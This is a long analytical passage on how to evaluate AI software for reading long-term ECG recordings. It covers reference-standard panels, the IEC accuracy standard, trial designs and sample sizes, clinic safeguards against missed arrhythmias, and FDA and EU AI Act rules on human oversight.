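Even when a recording is read in full, someone has to decide what it contains, and cardiologists often disagree. *A Review of the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Electrophysiology* describes a study that compared individual cardiologists and a neural network with a committee's consensus. On the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value and is 1 for a perfect reader, the cardiologists averaged 0.780 and the network scored 0.837. Wijesurendra and colleagues cite the same figures in support of the algorithm used in the AMALFI trial. The network agreed with the committee more closely than the average cardiologist did, but both might have scored differently against another committee.

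The consensus panels in DRAI MARTINI protect against one person's mistake, but Johnson and colleagues don't report how often the three members initially disagreed or whether a second panel would have reached the same answer. They acknowledge that panel members may have been more or less careful than with their own patients.

The panels also had some help from the model, because their screens showed where it had detected heartbeats, though not how it had classified them. The experts could move or add beats. Strips that both methods had labelled were shown with the model's beat positions, which made it harder to guess where a strip came from, since technicians might not have corrected every position. Showing the model's positions probably had little effect on the results, because the model and the technicians' program agreed on the positions of nearly all the beats.

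A panel's mistakes can make software look better or worse than it is. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that the effect depends on whether the test and the reference standard tend to be wrong about the same patients. If the panel and the model both mistake noise for ventricular tachycardia, a false alarm counts as a correct finding. If only the panel is wrong, the model's correct answer counts as an error.

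When a rhythm is rare, a few such mistakes can noticeably change a model's measured accuracy. In DRAI MARTINI, the panels confirmed the model's reports of long ventricular tachycardia in about seven of every 1,000 patients. If two of those seven confirmations were wrong, the model's positive predictive value would be about 20% instead of 27%.

### What the international standard tests

Manufacturers can also test their software against IEC 60601-2-47, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for ambulatory ECG systems (second edition, IEC 2012). The standard covers both electrical safety and the accuracy of automatic analysis. For the accuracy tests, manufacturers run their software on the public databases that PhysioNet describes and compare the software's labels with the cardiologists' marks.

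The protocol requires manufacturers to run the software without human intervention and report results for every recording, so a good average can't hide a recording on which the software failed badly. The software must place each beat within 150 milliseconds of the reference mark. Manufacturers must also report how many beats the software missed while it had stopped analysing because of noise or signal loss, which discourages them from improving their results by declaring difficult signal unreadable.

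The rules for episodes are more lenient. An AF episode counts as detected if the software marks any part of it, so marking one second of a ten-minute episode gives an episode sensitivity of 100%. A separate measure of duration would show that most of the episode was missed. The 80% overlap rule in DRAI MARTINI would have counted the same label as a miss.

The tests also use little signal. The recordings last from eight minutes to two hours, and the first five minutes of each don't count. A manufacturer that claims its software detects AF must test the software on at least two of the databases, which together provide about one day of signal. Software that produced one false AF episode every 100 hours would probably produce none in that test but average more than three in a 14-day recording.

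The standard requires accuracy measures for individual beats, runs of premature beats, AF and ventricular fibrillation, but not for pauses or atrioventricular block, even though the physician's report must list any pauses the system detects. Two of the five critical arrhythmias in DRAI MARTINI therefore have no required accuracy test. The standard also sets no minimum sensitivity for detecting arrhythmias in these tests, so buyers have to decide whether the figures manufacturers must report are good enough.

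The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) adopted the standard word for word in the United States. AAMI's *Medical electrical equipment* (2012) states that much of its wording comes from an American document of 1998. The later edition of that document, AAMI's *Testing and reporting performance results of cardiac rhythm and ST segment measurement* (2012), warns that the test databases lack a representative sample of arrhythmias from outside the ventricles and of the noise common in practice. It calls the test results "uncertain indicators of performance in clinical settings".

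Developers can apply the standard's methods to their own data, as Medicalgorithmics did when it validated DeepRhythmAI on 15,188 strips from 12,330 recordings. This sample is much more varied than the public databases, but it still tests the software only on strips of 30 seconds or less. AAMI also limits its protocol to algorithms and excludes systems that rely on intensive work by a skilled user, so a good result doesn't show whether a technician or physician will handle the flags correctly.

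## What trial would test the reader as well as the algorithm?

An accurate algorithm can still lead to inaccurate diagnoses, because a physician decides what to do with its output. *Co-pilot Not Autopilot* (2026), an article for heart specialists, cites a randomised trial that gave some physicians a leading language model and others only conventional resources. The physicians with the model scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than either group, so anyone who had tested only the model would have expected a large benefit.

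DRAI MARTINI didn't test the reader of long ECGs either, because Johnson and colleagues compared only labels and no physician acted on them. A trial that tests the reader as well has to compare the reports physicians sign under two workflows, such as review of only what the algorithm flags and full review by a technician. Several designs can do this, and the weaker ones cost much less.

### Before-and-after comparisons

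The simplest design compares a clinic's results before and after it introduces the software. It involves real readers and real patients, and it can show whether staff see fewer alerts or finish sooner, but it is poor at showing why. In the Scottish study of insertable monitors, for example, the filter caused only part of the fall in alerts. If a clinic diagnosed less ventricular tachycardia after moving to flagged-only review, its readers might be missing arrhythmias, rejecting more false detections or seeing healthier patients.

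A stepped-wedge trial is a stronger design. Several clinics switch to the new workflow on randomly assigned dates, so some clinics still work the old way until the last one switches. Researchers can then separate the effect of the software from changes that affect every clinic, such as a new guideline or a busy winter.

### The same recordings, read twice

In a crossover study, the same people read with and without AI, and a random half of them start with AI. If they read the same recordings both times, differences in reader skill or case difficulty cannot explain a gap between the two conditions. The Paris comparison of 1,000 Holters lacked this safeguard because each platform had its own group of readers.

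*Reinventing the echocardiography workflow*, a review of AI for heart ultrasound, lists a randomised crossover trial from 2026 with four sonographers and 585 examinations. AI measurement shortened an examination from 14.3 to 13.0 minutes and increased the number of measurements 3.4-fold. A study that recorded only time would have missed the larger effect, the increase in measurements. But the sonographers knew when they had AI, and four people are too few to represent the profession.

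The main weakness of a crossover study is that readers may remember the recordings. A cardiologist who saw a dramatic run of ventricular tachycardia in March may recognise it in April. Researchers therefore leave a gap between readings, called a washout period. It was four weeks in the Brno experiment with short ECGs. Alternating which condition comes first spreads the benefit of memory over both, but it also makes them look more alike than they are. Giving each recording to one reader with AI and a different reader without it avoids the problem but requires more readers.

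### Planted misses and false flags

These designs reveal little about how readers behave when the software fails, because good software rarely fails. The model in DRAI MARTINI missed about three diagnoses per 1,000 patients, so collecting 100 misses would take some 31,000 recordings. Researchers could collect them faster by planting errors. They might take archived recordings with a known arrhythmia, remove the software's flag and include one in every 50 recordings on a reader's worklist. After 5,000 recordings they would have 100 planted misses, enough to estimate, to within about ten percentage points, how often readers find unflagged arrhythmias.

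The same method can measure commission errors, by placing false flags on noise, and wrongful rejections, by placing correct flags on unusual-looking arrhythmias. If readers review only flagged strips, planting misses would be pointless because readers would never see them, but planted true and false flags would still show how readers handle the strips they receive.

Archived recordings also keep the test safe, because no flag is removed from the recording of a patient who is waiting for a result. The planted errors must be rare, since readers who notice that the software is often wrong will check it more carefully than they would in a clinic. A test with planted errors can measure how readers respond to a failure, but not how many patients the whole workflow fails.

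### Randomising recordings or clinics

A randomised trial can test the reader as well as the algorithm. A computer randomly assigns each new recording to a workflow with or without AI flags, so the two groups of patients differ only by chance. Every physician receives both kinds of report, which makes the comparison precise but allows habits from one workflow to affect the other. For example, a physician used to AI flags may start skimming the recordings without them too.

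Randomising whole clinics avoids the spillover and tests the service as patients would meet it, including delays, staffing and workarounds. TRICORDER, a British trial of an AI stethoscope that records an ECG and heart sounds for about 15 seconds, shows why testing routine use can matter. ICT&health's *AI-stethoscoop werkt, maar heeft weinig invloed op praktijk* reports that 96 of 205 general practices received the device and 109 continued as before. After a year, the practices with the device had diagnosed no more heart failure, AF or valve disease than the others. Of the practices given the device, 40% had stopped using it and another 40% used it little, partly because staff had to copy its results into the patient's record by hand.

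Among patients whom doctors examined with the stethoscope, the detection rate for AF was 3.45 times as high as among comparable patients in the control group. StatsChat (2026), a New Zealand statistics blog, points out that this comparison is no longer randomised, because doctors chose whom to examine. The result therefore depends on how well the researchers matched those patients with others. If physicians in the flagged-only group of a Holter trial sometimes asked for the full recording, researchers might likewise be tempted to compare patients by the type of review they actually received. The main analysis should keep those patients in their randomly assigned group, because requests for the full recording are part of how the workflow performs.

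Randomised trials can also end without a clear answer. 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence augmented decision making failed to show non-inferiority* covers PROTEUS, in which clinicians chose patients for coronary angiography (an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries) with or without AI. The trial could not rule out that decisions with AI were worse by more than the agreed margin, but this does not show that they were worse. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that further analyses suggested a benefit for less experienced clinicians and for hard-to-interpret images. These findings are worth testing in another trial, but they don't change the main result of this one.

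### Following patients for strokes, faints and deaths

Better reports are useful only if they improve patients' outcomes. A trial could count strokes, further fainting, pacemaker implantations, deaths and bleeding from anticoagulants, to measure the harm from false alarms and over-diagnosis as well as from misses. These outcomes also don't depend on a panel's opinion of an ECG strip.

Clinical events are rare, and only a few depend on how somebody read the ECG. According to Medical Xpress, 22 patients in one PROTEUS group and 19 in the other had an event during follow-up. For AF screening, Wijesurendra and colleagues note that any effect on clinical outcomes depends on a sustained increase in AF detection.

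A trial that compared stroke rates between the two workflows would have to be very large. In DRAI MARTINI, the model found AF in about 11 more patients per 1,000 than the technicians did. Suppose that treatment prevents two strokes a year per 100 such patients, and that 1% of all monitored patients have a stroke each year. The better workflow would then prevent about 0.2 strokes per 1,000 monitored patients a year, and a one-year trial would need roughly three million patients per group to detect the difference.

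Pacemaker implantation is a more practical outcome because it often follows soon after the diagnosis. The model found complete heart block in 3.5 more patients per 1,000. If all of them received a pacemaker they would otherwise have gone without, and 2% of patients received one anyway, the trial would need about 27,000 patients per group. More pacemakers are not necessarily better, so the trial would also have to check whether the patients needed them.

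### EchoNet-RCT: hiding who read first

One trial in cardiology has already tested an algorithm and its readers together. *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023) describes EchoNet-RCT, a trial of how ejection fraction is assessed. Ejection fraction is the percentage of blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. Normally a sonographer traces the ventricle on an ultrasound video, and a cardiologist checks and corrects the tracing. In the trial, a computer randomly assigned 3,495 archived ultrasound studies to a first tracing by AI or a sonographer. Ten cardiologists then made the final assessment without knowing which had done the tracing.

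The cardiologists changed the ejection fraction estimate by more than five percentage points in 16.8% of the AI group and 27.2% of the sonographer group. They took a median of 54 seconds in the AI group and 64 seconds in the sonographer group. Using AI also saved the sonographers' time, a median of 119 seconds.

To hide whether the AI or a sonographer had done the tracing, the team had the AI trace only one heartbeat per video, as a busy sonographer would, although it could trace them all. They also matched the number of camera views that the sonographers used. When asked to guess the source, the cardiologists were right for 32% of studies, wrong for 24% and unsure for the rest. Such blinding prevents cardiologists' opinions of the AI from affecting how readily they correct it.

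The main outcome has a serious weakness, because a cardiologist who approved every tracing without looking would have given both groups a perfect score. The trial by He and colleagues offers some evidence of anchoring, the pull towards the first reading. In the AI group, the final values differed from the AI's by 2.8 points on average, but by 6.3 points from an earlier cardiologist's reading of the same study, which was used as a safety check. In the sonographer group, the average difference from the earlier reading was larger, at 7.2 points, so anchoring alone doesn't explain the AI's advantage.

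iRhythm's *AVALON*, a marketing page for the Zio patch, has a similar weakness. It advertises "99% physician agreement" with the final reports. That could mean the reports are excellent, or that physicians rarely look for anything beyond them.

EchoNet-RCT has other limits. It took place at one American hospital and did not follow patients. The team excluded 274 studies because the sonographers could not trace the ventricle, so the AI was not tested on the worst images. *Reinventing the echocardiography workflow* adds that some of the researchers are inventors, though the trial had no outside funding.

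### What the same trial would look like with Holters

For long ECGs, the first reading would be a draft report. A computer would assign each recording a draft based on either the AI's flags alone or a technician's full review. Both kinds of draft would have the same layout, wording and number of example strips. A cardiologist would correct and sign the draft without knowing its source.

Counting corrections would be even more misleading here than with ultrasound. A cardiologist can see a wrong tracing of the ventricle on the screen, but a missed run of ventricular tachycardia leaves no strip in the draft to correct, so a report that omitted every arrhythmia might pass unchanged. The main outcome should therefore be the share of patients with a critical arrhythmia whose signed report includes it, judged by experts who have seen neither draft. These experts would also have to read at least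 a random sample of recordings in full to find arrhythmias that both workflows missed.

Blinding would be harder as well, because cardiologists might soon recognise the AI by its many false alarms for ventricular tachycardia. Removing some of those alarms to disguise the AI would change the product being tested. A blinded trial also can't measure how trust affects reading, because physicians in a real clinic know whether AI or a technician prepared the report. A second comparison, in which some cardiologists receive the same AI drafts but are told the source, would measure that effect separately.

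The trial should also record whether and when cardiologists open the full signal. In EchoNet-RCT, cardiologists had the entire ultrasound study, usually 60 to 120 videos. A Holter trial could give a third group of readers access to the full recording, to measure how many missed arrhythmias they find when they can search for them.

### SCOUT: reviewing only the uncertain cases

SCOUT, a Chinese trial from 2026, tested something closer to flagged-only review, though not with ECGs. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, classified patients' type of coronary heart disease from their records. To find unreliable answers, the software checked whether a different model gave a different answer, whether the first model changed its answer when run again, and whether a third model found flaws in the reasoning. Clinicians reviewed the uncertain answers, and the software accepted the rest without review.

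The registration, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Scalable Clinical Oversight of Large Language Models Via Uncertainty Triangulation (SCOUT)*, describes a trial with 110 cases and seven clinicians at Fuwai Hospital in Beijing, from junior residents to attending physicians. For comparison, the clinicians would also work in the usual way and review every AI answer. The primary outcome was review time per case, and diagnostic accuracy was a secondary outcome.

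The team presented the trial at the European Society of Cardiology's congress on 29 August 2026. The talk's title, ESC's *Clinicians need to review only half of LLM outputs* (2026), gives the main finding, including that this reduced review preserves diagnostic accuracy. No paper with the figures seems to have appeared by early October.

Even if the software accepted half of the 110 cases and got them all right, the true error rate among accepted cases could still be about 5%. Adding clinicians would not reduce that uncertainty, because nobody reviews those cases and all seven clinicians are given the same answer. The trial would also almost certainly show that the software saves time, since clinicians who skip half the cases will finish sooner unless the other half take twice as long.

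The registration is inconsistent about which cases clinicians review. One passage has every clinician reviewing all 110 cases both in full and with SCOUT, while another assigns 54 cases to full review and 56 to SCOUT. If the sets are separate, one might be easier than the other. Reviewing the same cases twice would avoid that, but clinicians' memory of the first review would then be a problem. Syfrah (2026), a website that republishes registrations, lists the trial as running only from 19 to 28 February, which leaves at most nine days for a washout period.

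A cardiologist could apply the idea to Holters by reviewing only the recordings that the software classifies with low confidence. The dangerous recordings would be those it classifies wrongly with high confidence, and 110 cases are too few to estimate how common these are.

### How many recordings would it take?

A trial of flagged-only review would usually need a non-inferiority margin, like the Paris study. Suppose that both workflows find 95% of arrhythmias. The number of patients with an arrhythmia needed in each group is roughly

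*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *d*²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two sensitivities and *d* is the margin. The 1.96 limits to 2.5% the risk of approving a workflow that is exactly as bad as the margin allows. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, an 80% chance of success if the two workflows really are equal. With a margin of three percentage points,

*n* = 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0475) / 0.03² ≈ 828.

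Researchers don't know in advance who has an arrhythmia, so they need more recordings than that. If 22.2% of recordings contain one, as in the Paris study, each group needs about 3,730, or nearly 7,500 in total. The margin makes an enormous difference:

| Margin | Misses allowed per 100 arrhythmias, if the old workflow misses 5 | Patients with an arrhythmia per group | Recordings per group |
|---|---|---|---|
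| 10 points | up to 15 | 75 | 340 |
| 5 points | up to 10 | 298 | 1,340 |
| 3 points | up to 8 | 828 | 3,730 |
| 1 point | up to 6 | 7,460 | 33,600 |

Fiorina and colleagues chose a margin of ten points, which on these assumptions would allow three times as many misses. The uncertainty in their result is 2.1 points either way, much smaller than that margin, but 222 abnormal recordings would give an uncertainty of nearly four points. This suggests that their detection rate of 95.6% is the share of a much larger number of recordings, perhaps all 1,000, that each platform classified correctly. If so, the ten-point margin would have allowed 100 more misclassified recordings, and the result would not show that the loss of sensitivity was below three points.

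No formula gives the right margin. He and colleagues set theirs at five points because that was smaller than the natural variation between repeated human readings. For missed arrhythmias, harm is a better starting point. A clinic might tolerate three more misses per 100 for short runs of supraventricular tachycardia but not for complete heart block. With a single margin for all critical arrhythmias, good results for AF, which is common, can obscure poor results for rarer rhythms. But separate margins require larger trials. About seven in 1,000 patients in DRAI MARTINI had a long run of ventricular tachycardia, so finding 828 patients with that rhythm would take about 118,000 recordings per group.

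The required sample size also depends heavily on the assumed detection rate. If flagged-only review finds 94% of arrhythmias instead of 95%, each group needs about 2,040 patients with an arrhythmia. If it finds 97%, 240 are enough. Planners' assumptions can be far off. He and colleagues expected large corrections in 5% of the AI group and 8% of the sonographer group, but the actual rates were more than three times as high.

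Randomising clinics instead of recordings requires more patients, because patients at the same clinic share the same readers and habits. If each clinic contributed 50 patients with an arrhythmia, and 2% of the variation in detection came from differences between clinics, the trial would need nearly twice as many patients. Processing every recording under both workflows, with different readers for each, would reduce the number of recordings needed to about 3,730 in total, or fewer if the two workflows tend to miss the same arrhythmias.

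A trial that compared only how many patients receive a diagnosis in each group would not need the expert panel, but it would need about 59,000 recordings per group. Randomisation would make the comparison fair, but a drop of three percentage points in sensitivity would lower the share of patients with a diagnosis only from 21.1% to 20.4%. Chance differences between the groups in how many patients have an arrhythmia could easily hide a change that small.

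### Readers who know that they are in a trial

People tend to work differently when researchers are watching them, a change known as the Hawthorne effect. In a blinded trial with two active workflows, it should affect both groups about equally, so the comparison remains fair even if everyone reads more carefully than usual. But if complacency leads cardiologists to skip the unflagged signal in routine practice, a trial in which they search it diligently will make full access to the recording look safer than it is.

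Researchers often add abnormal cases to save money. If half the recordings contained an arrhythmia, each group in the example would need 1,656 recordings instead of 3,730. But readers would expect to find something and would probably miss fewer arrhythmias. A trial can limit both problems by mixing its test recordings into the normal worklist for several months. Readers would have to agree to this beforehand, but they wouldn't need to know which recordings were part of the test.

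The length of the trial matters because readers' trust in the algorithm changes with experience. A reader may check everything in the first week, check less after a hundred correct flags and become careful again after one embarrassing mistake. In TRICORDER, use of the stethoscope declined over time, which a two-week trial would have missed. A Holter trial could compare readers' error rates in the first and sixth months, then have them read some recordings without AI to see whether their skills had declined.

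Software also changes during a long trial. EchoNet-RCT used a model fixed at the start. Fiorina and colleagues list frequent automatic updates among the advantages of the Cardiologs platform, yet their 2022 study tested a version from 2019. If a trial freezes the software, its results may describe a product that clinics can no longer buy. If it allows updates, it needs to log which version analyzed each recording. A series of planted errors after each update would show whether readers had noticed the change.

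### Registered trials and reporting guidelines

Web searches in October 2026 found no randomised trial of AI-assisted or flagged-only Holter reading, though one may be registered under another description. The Spanish evaluation of Cardiologs, *The inclusion of a Holter Reading software in the clinical practice*, is a self-described real-world implementation study. The nearest registered trial, which Syfrah also lists, began in November 2025 with a planned enrolment of 11,492 patients. It tests whether an AI-ECG strategy leads to more timely treatment for people who need a pacemaker or similar device. That outcome would suit a Holter trial well, but the registration's summary does not mention long recordings.

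He and colleagues followed two guidelines that can also be used for a Holter trial, SPIRIT-AI for the protocol and CONSORT-AI for the published results. Under CONSORT-AI, researchers should report the software version, how they handled poor-quality input, what expertise users needed, how the output contributed to decisions and what errors the software made. Earlier studies have their own guidelines, STARD-AI for diagnostic accuracy and DECIDE-AI for small first tests in clinical use. All four cover what researchers should report, so a trial can comply fully and still have a margin as wide as ten points or only seven readers.

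## What can a clinic do to catch what the software and the reader miss?

Until a trial compares signed reports, clinics have to choose safeguards on weaker evidence. Nobody seems to have measured how many missed arrhythmias the safeguards below would find in long recordings. It is easier to estimate what resources they need and which errors they can catch. Some have a person review parts of the recording that the software did not flag, while others add a second review of flags that a reader has already judged.

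### Strips that someone always reads

In many services, a person checks a short list of places in the recording regardless of what the software flagged. These are usually the moments when the patient pressed the button, the fastest and slowest heart rates, and the longest pauses. Checking them can catch omission errors, including episodes that the software detected but left out because they were too short. Each strip takes about 34 seconds to read at the average speed that Bisignani and colleagues measured for insertable monitors.

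Checks like these are not enough on their own. The technicians in Johnson and colleagues' DRAI MARTINI study already made similar checks and still missed 44.3 critical diagnoses per 1,000 patients. The checks may have prevented many more misses, but the study had no technicians who skipped them for comparison.

One weakness may be that the technicians looked at the fastest and slowest minutes, and a minute is too long to isolate a brief event. Suppose a patient's heart beats 60 times a minute during sleep and then races at 150 for 12 seconds. The average for that minute is only 78, well below the same patient's rate when climbing stairs, so it would not be the fastest minute. A list of the fastest runs of ten beats would put the episode near the top. A four-second pause lowers a minute's rate only from 70 to about 65, so the longest gaps between beats need their own list.

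Such lists depend on the software finding the beats, which it does well, rather than naming the rhythm, where it makes more mistakes. They can still miss AF at a normal heart rate if the patient doesn't feel it.

### Random samples and unreadable time

Reading random samples of unflagged signal is very unlikely to catch a single brief episode. Ten one-minute samples from a 14-day recording have about a 1 in 1,700 chance of including any part of one 12-second run of ventricular tachycardia. Random samples are better at catching long episodes. If the software has missed AF that fills 5% of the recording, ten samples have a 40% chance of including some of it.

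Random checks are more useful for testing the service. A clinic that scrolls through two complete unflagged recordings a week, at 20 minutes each, covers about 100 a year. If it finds no missed arrhythmia, the true miss rate could still be as high as 3%, which is too high to be reassuring. If ten clinics using the same software pooled their results and still found none, that limit could fall to 0.3%.

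Showing unreadable time on the report protects against false reassurance and adds almost no work for readers, since the software already marks noise. Along with the percentage of unreadable time, the report should show when the gaps fell and whether the patient pressed the button during one, because 4% of a two-week recording could be thousands of scattered seconds or one whole night.

The clinic also needs a rule for when to record again. *Design and rationale of the RISC-trial* (Boel, Peeters and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch trial in which people who have fainted wear a patch for five days. Because the main outcome depends on the first 24 hours, the team requires at least 24 hours of adequate signal, and staff reapply a loose patch only during that period. A clinic could likewise base its rule on what it needs to learn from the recording.

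### Thresholds that fit the patient

Setting reporting thresholds by the reason for referral can recover findings that the software detects but leaves out of the report. A physician looking for AF after a stroke may not need to know about every short pause, but a three-second pause could explain another patient's dizziness.

Lower thresholds do not always produce many more false alarms. In DRAI MARTINI, 78% of the model's reports of pauses between 2 and 3.5 seconds were correct, compared with 66% for longer pauses. The bigger problem is that short pauses are common. The published rates imply that the model would report them in about 21 of every 100 patients. At one strip per patient, that adds only 12 minutes of reading per 100 recordings, but physicians would also have to decide what to do about the pauses, many of which are harmless. Using the lower threshold only for patients with fainting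 or dizziness would avoid much of that work, although no study cited here shows that doing so improves diagnosis.

### Hiding the label, or offering several

A reader can name the rhythm on each flagged strip before the software shows its label, though nobody can read all 14 days of signal before looking at the flags. Naming the rhythm first guards against commission errors and keeps the reader in practice, and it takes a few seconds per flag. The evidence comes from other medical images, where people who answered first lost only a little accuracy to wrong AI advice. Even with the label hidden, the reader knows that the software flagged the strip. Mixing in some ordinary strips would weaken this clue but add to the reading.

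Offering several possible labels is another way to reduce the influence of a wrong one. In the Brno experiment with short ECGs, fellows did better with four suggestions than with none. Based on the odds ratios that Novotny and colleagues report, a fellow who reads half the ECGs correctly unaided would get about 76% right with four suggestions, 89% with a single correct suggestion and 42% with a single wrong one. A single suggestion would therefore help this fellow more than four if it were right more than about 73% of the time.

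By that rough standard, one label would be enough for AF in DRAI MARTINI, where 82% of the model's reports were right, but several would be better for long ventricular tachycardia, where only 27% were. The lists in the experiment always included the right answer, but a real list won't always, so it would need options for "noise" and "none of these". The experiment doesn't show how much reading time the extra choices add, because Novotny and colleagues set no time limit and did not time the readings.

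### Test cases for the readers

Readers seldom learn that an arrhythmia they dismissed was real, and their confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. A clinic can give them feedback by mixing archived strips with known answers into the worklist and revealing the answers afterwards. Airport security similarly uses software to insert pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

As in a trial, planted cases can show when readers wrongly accept or dismiss a flag and, if they have the full signal, when they overlook an arrhythmia. Reading five strips a week takes about three minutes, plus the time to prepare them and keep them out of patients' records. If a reader judged 50 strips in a year and got 90% right, their true accuracy would be within about eight percentage points of that. This is precise enough to identify a struggling reader but not to rank colleagues. It is unknown whether the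 feedback makes ECG readers more accurate.

### A second reader

In the RISC trial, an experienced clinician analyses every recording on the Cardiologs platform, and a second expert then carries out an independent quality check. Boel and colleagues plan to enrol 640 patients with a low or intermediate risk of a cardiac cause, half of whom will go home at once while the rest stay for 24 hours of monitoring.

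The trial tests early discharge and gives every recording the extra check, so it can't show what the check adds. Data from the team on how often the experts disagreed would help. The protocol's description of the Holter analysis doesn't specify whether the checker sees the first clinician's result or looks at unflagged signal.

If two readers each dismissed 5% of true flags independently, both would dismiss only one in 400. Real readers will agree on mistakes more often than that, because they see the same poor signal and may lack the same evidence. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a capture beat, a normal beat that breaks through during a fast rhythm with wide complexes. One proves that the rhythm is ventricular tachycardia, but it may lie outside the strip. The checker should therefore be able to open the minutes on either side of the strip.

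Reading everything twice roughly doubles the work. A cheaper version sends the second reader only the critical flags that the first reader dismissed.

### One week with 100 recordings

How do these costs compare in practice? The example below estimates the added time for two safeguards, the strips that someone always reads and the second look at dismissed critical flags. It makes these assumptions:

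- The clinic receives 100 recordings a week, each 14 days long, and AI findings go directly to a physician.
- Its patients and software resemble those in DRAI MARTINI. Per 1,000 patients, the model correctly reports 226 critical findings and misses 3.2.
- The model produces one false critical event in every six recordings, or about 17 a week.
- The physician dismisses all the false events and, wrongly, 5% of the true findings. Each dismissal leaves one strip to check.
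- The always-read list has eight strips per recording: three symptom marks, the two fastest runs, the slowest minute and the two longest pauses.
- A strip takes 34 seconds, and each safeguard catches half of the missed findings it could catch.

| | Always-read strips | Second look at dismissed critical flags |
|---|---|---|
| Strips per week | 800 | 18 |
| Added time per week | 7.6 hours | 10 minutes |
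| Added time at the fastest and slowest speeds in Bisignani and colleagues' study | 5 to 30 hours | 7 to 40 minutes |
| True findings it could recover per week | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Findings it does recover | 1 every 6 weeks | 1 every 2 weeks |
| Added time per recovered finding | 47 hours | 18 minutes |

On these assumptions, the second look recovers more findings in a tiny fraction of the time. The 5% is a guess, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Even if the physician wrongly dismissed only 1% of true findings, recovering each missed finding would take less than an hour and a half. If false alarms were at the upper end of the middle range in DRAI MARTINI, the second look would take about an hour a week.

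The always-read strips are more worthwhile when the software misses more. If it missed 10% of critical arrhythmias, the reading time per recovered finding would fall from 47 hours to about seven. A clinic could also read only the symptom marks, which would take less than three hours a week.

### What American rules require

Companies can sell this kind of software in the United States once the FDA clears it as substantially equivalent to a product already on the market. The clearances describe the AI as an aid to a clinician. In its 2025 clearance of the Cardiologs Holter Platform, the FDA specifies that physicians are to use the results "on an advisory basis only" and not as the sole means of diagnosis. Innolitics, which indexes FDA clearances, shows a similar limit for AccurECG, another company's product.

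According to the clearance for DeepRhythmAI (FDA, 2025), qualified health professionals should also "review and confirm the analytic result". The software has no user interface of its own and, according to the clearance summary, is meant to feed other software that ECG technicians use. Medicalgorithmics also sells such software, the DeepRhythm Platform. According to that product's clearance (FDA, 2024), a technician reviews the signal and the AI's labels and publishes the report, which a physician then reviews. This workflow includes the technician, whom Johnson and colleagues propose to remove.

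The wording does not clearly forbid direct-to-physician reporting, because a physician is also a qualified health professional. These clearances also do not set a minimum share of the signal that a person must see. The 2025 clearance extended DeepRhythmAI to single-lead patches, based on standard tests and the company's own recordings. Its public summary gives no sensitivity for these patches, and DRAI MARTINI used only two-lead recordings.

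Medicare, the public insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over, generally requires technicians at independent testing facilities to have a state licence or, where the state doesn't issue one, national certification. The rules are less strict for work that involves no contact with the patient. For ECGs that patients transmit during monitoring, Medicare's coverage policy calls for a technician on duty around the clock who can reach a physician at any time. A clinic that wanted to drop its technicians would need to check that it could still bill for the service.

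In 2007, the American Heart Association and two other American societies recommended that a physician over-read every computer-based ECG report. Novotny and colleagues cite more recent recommendations to do the same. This advice concerns standard ECGs, where the physician sees the whole signal on one page, so it doesn't settle how much of a two-week recording a physician should open.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

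Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article defines as a possible tendency to rely too readily on that output.

Awareness of automation bias is weak protection on its own, as the Pakistani trial of AI-trained physicians suggests, and it can't help a reader find an arrhythmia in a part of the recording that the service withholds. Companies and regulators may disagree about whether "effective" oversight of a long ECG requires access to the complete recording.

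Article 14 does not yet apply to medical devices. Under amendments that the European Union adopted on 8 July 2026, it will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in devices that an outside body must assess before sale. These generally include software that helps diagnose arrhythmias. Products already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

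The requirements may also change before 2028. The amendments allow the European Commission to limit some of them, including Article 14, where medical device law already gives equal protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify where those limits apply. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) describes a separate Commission proposal that would make medical device law the main framework for medical AI.

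Clinics must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, although the amended Act doesn't require them to guarantee any particular level of understanding. Test strips with feedback could be one such measure.

### Does a required human check make patients safer?

One reason to make a physician's check compulsory is that rejecting false alarms spares patients needless tests and treatment. The physician may also have information that the software lacks, such as whether the patient fainted or takes a drug that slows the heart.

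Johnson and colleagues argue against the technician's check but not the physician's. They say a growing volume of recordings may overburden technicians, which can lead to misdiagnosis and delayed treatment. They also point to mammography, where AI can replace one of the two physicians who read each image. Their results are strong evidence against requiring technicians to analyze recordings with older software instead of using the model, since that would have missed about 40 more critical diagnoses per 1,000 patients.

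DRAI MARTINI did not test a rule requiring technicians to check the model's output. The effect of such a rule would depend on what technicians could do with a flag. If they could delete flags and wrongly deleted 5% of the true ones, the clinic would miss about 11 diagnoses per 1,000 patients. Finding arrhythmias the model had missed would add back at most 3.2 per 1,000. If technicians could add findings and mark flags as doubtful, but not delete them, every true flag would still reach the physician. However, the check would take time, and the physician would still have to judge all the false alarms.

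Critics of compulsory review also worry that it could create a false sense of control. A physician's signature looks the same whether the physician saw ten strips or the whole recording, so a rule that required only a signature could lead patients to believe that someone had looked at the full two weeks. Supporters can reply that this is a reason for improving the check rather than dropping it. A report could state how much of the signal a person had viewed, which would take almost no extra work.

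Taking an extra day for a second check will usually matter little if the patient has already worn a patch for two weeks and posted it back. But if a device detects a long run of ventricular tachycardia while the patient is wearing it, waiting for a technician to confirm the finding could be dangerous. A service could avoid this delay by alerting a physician at once and having the technician check the recording afterwards, but the physician would then receive more false alarms, some of them at night.
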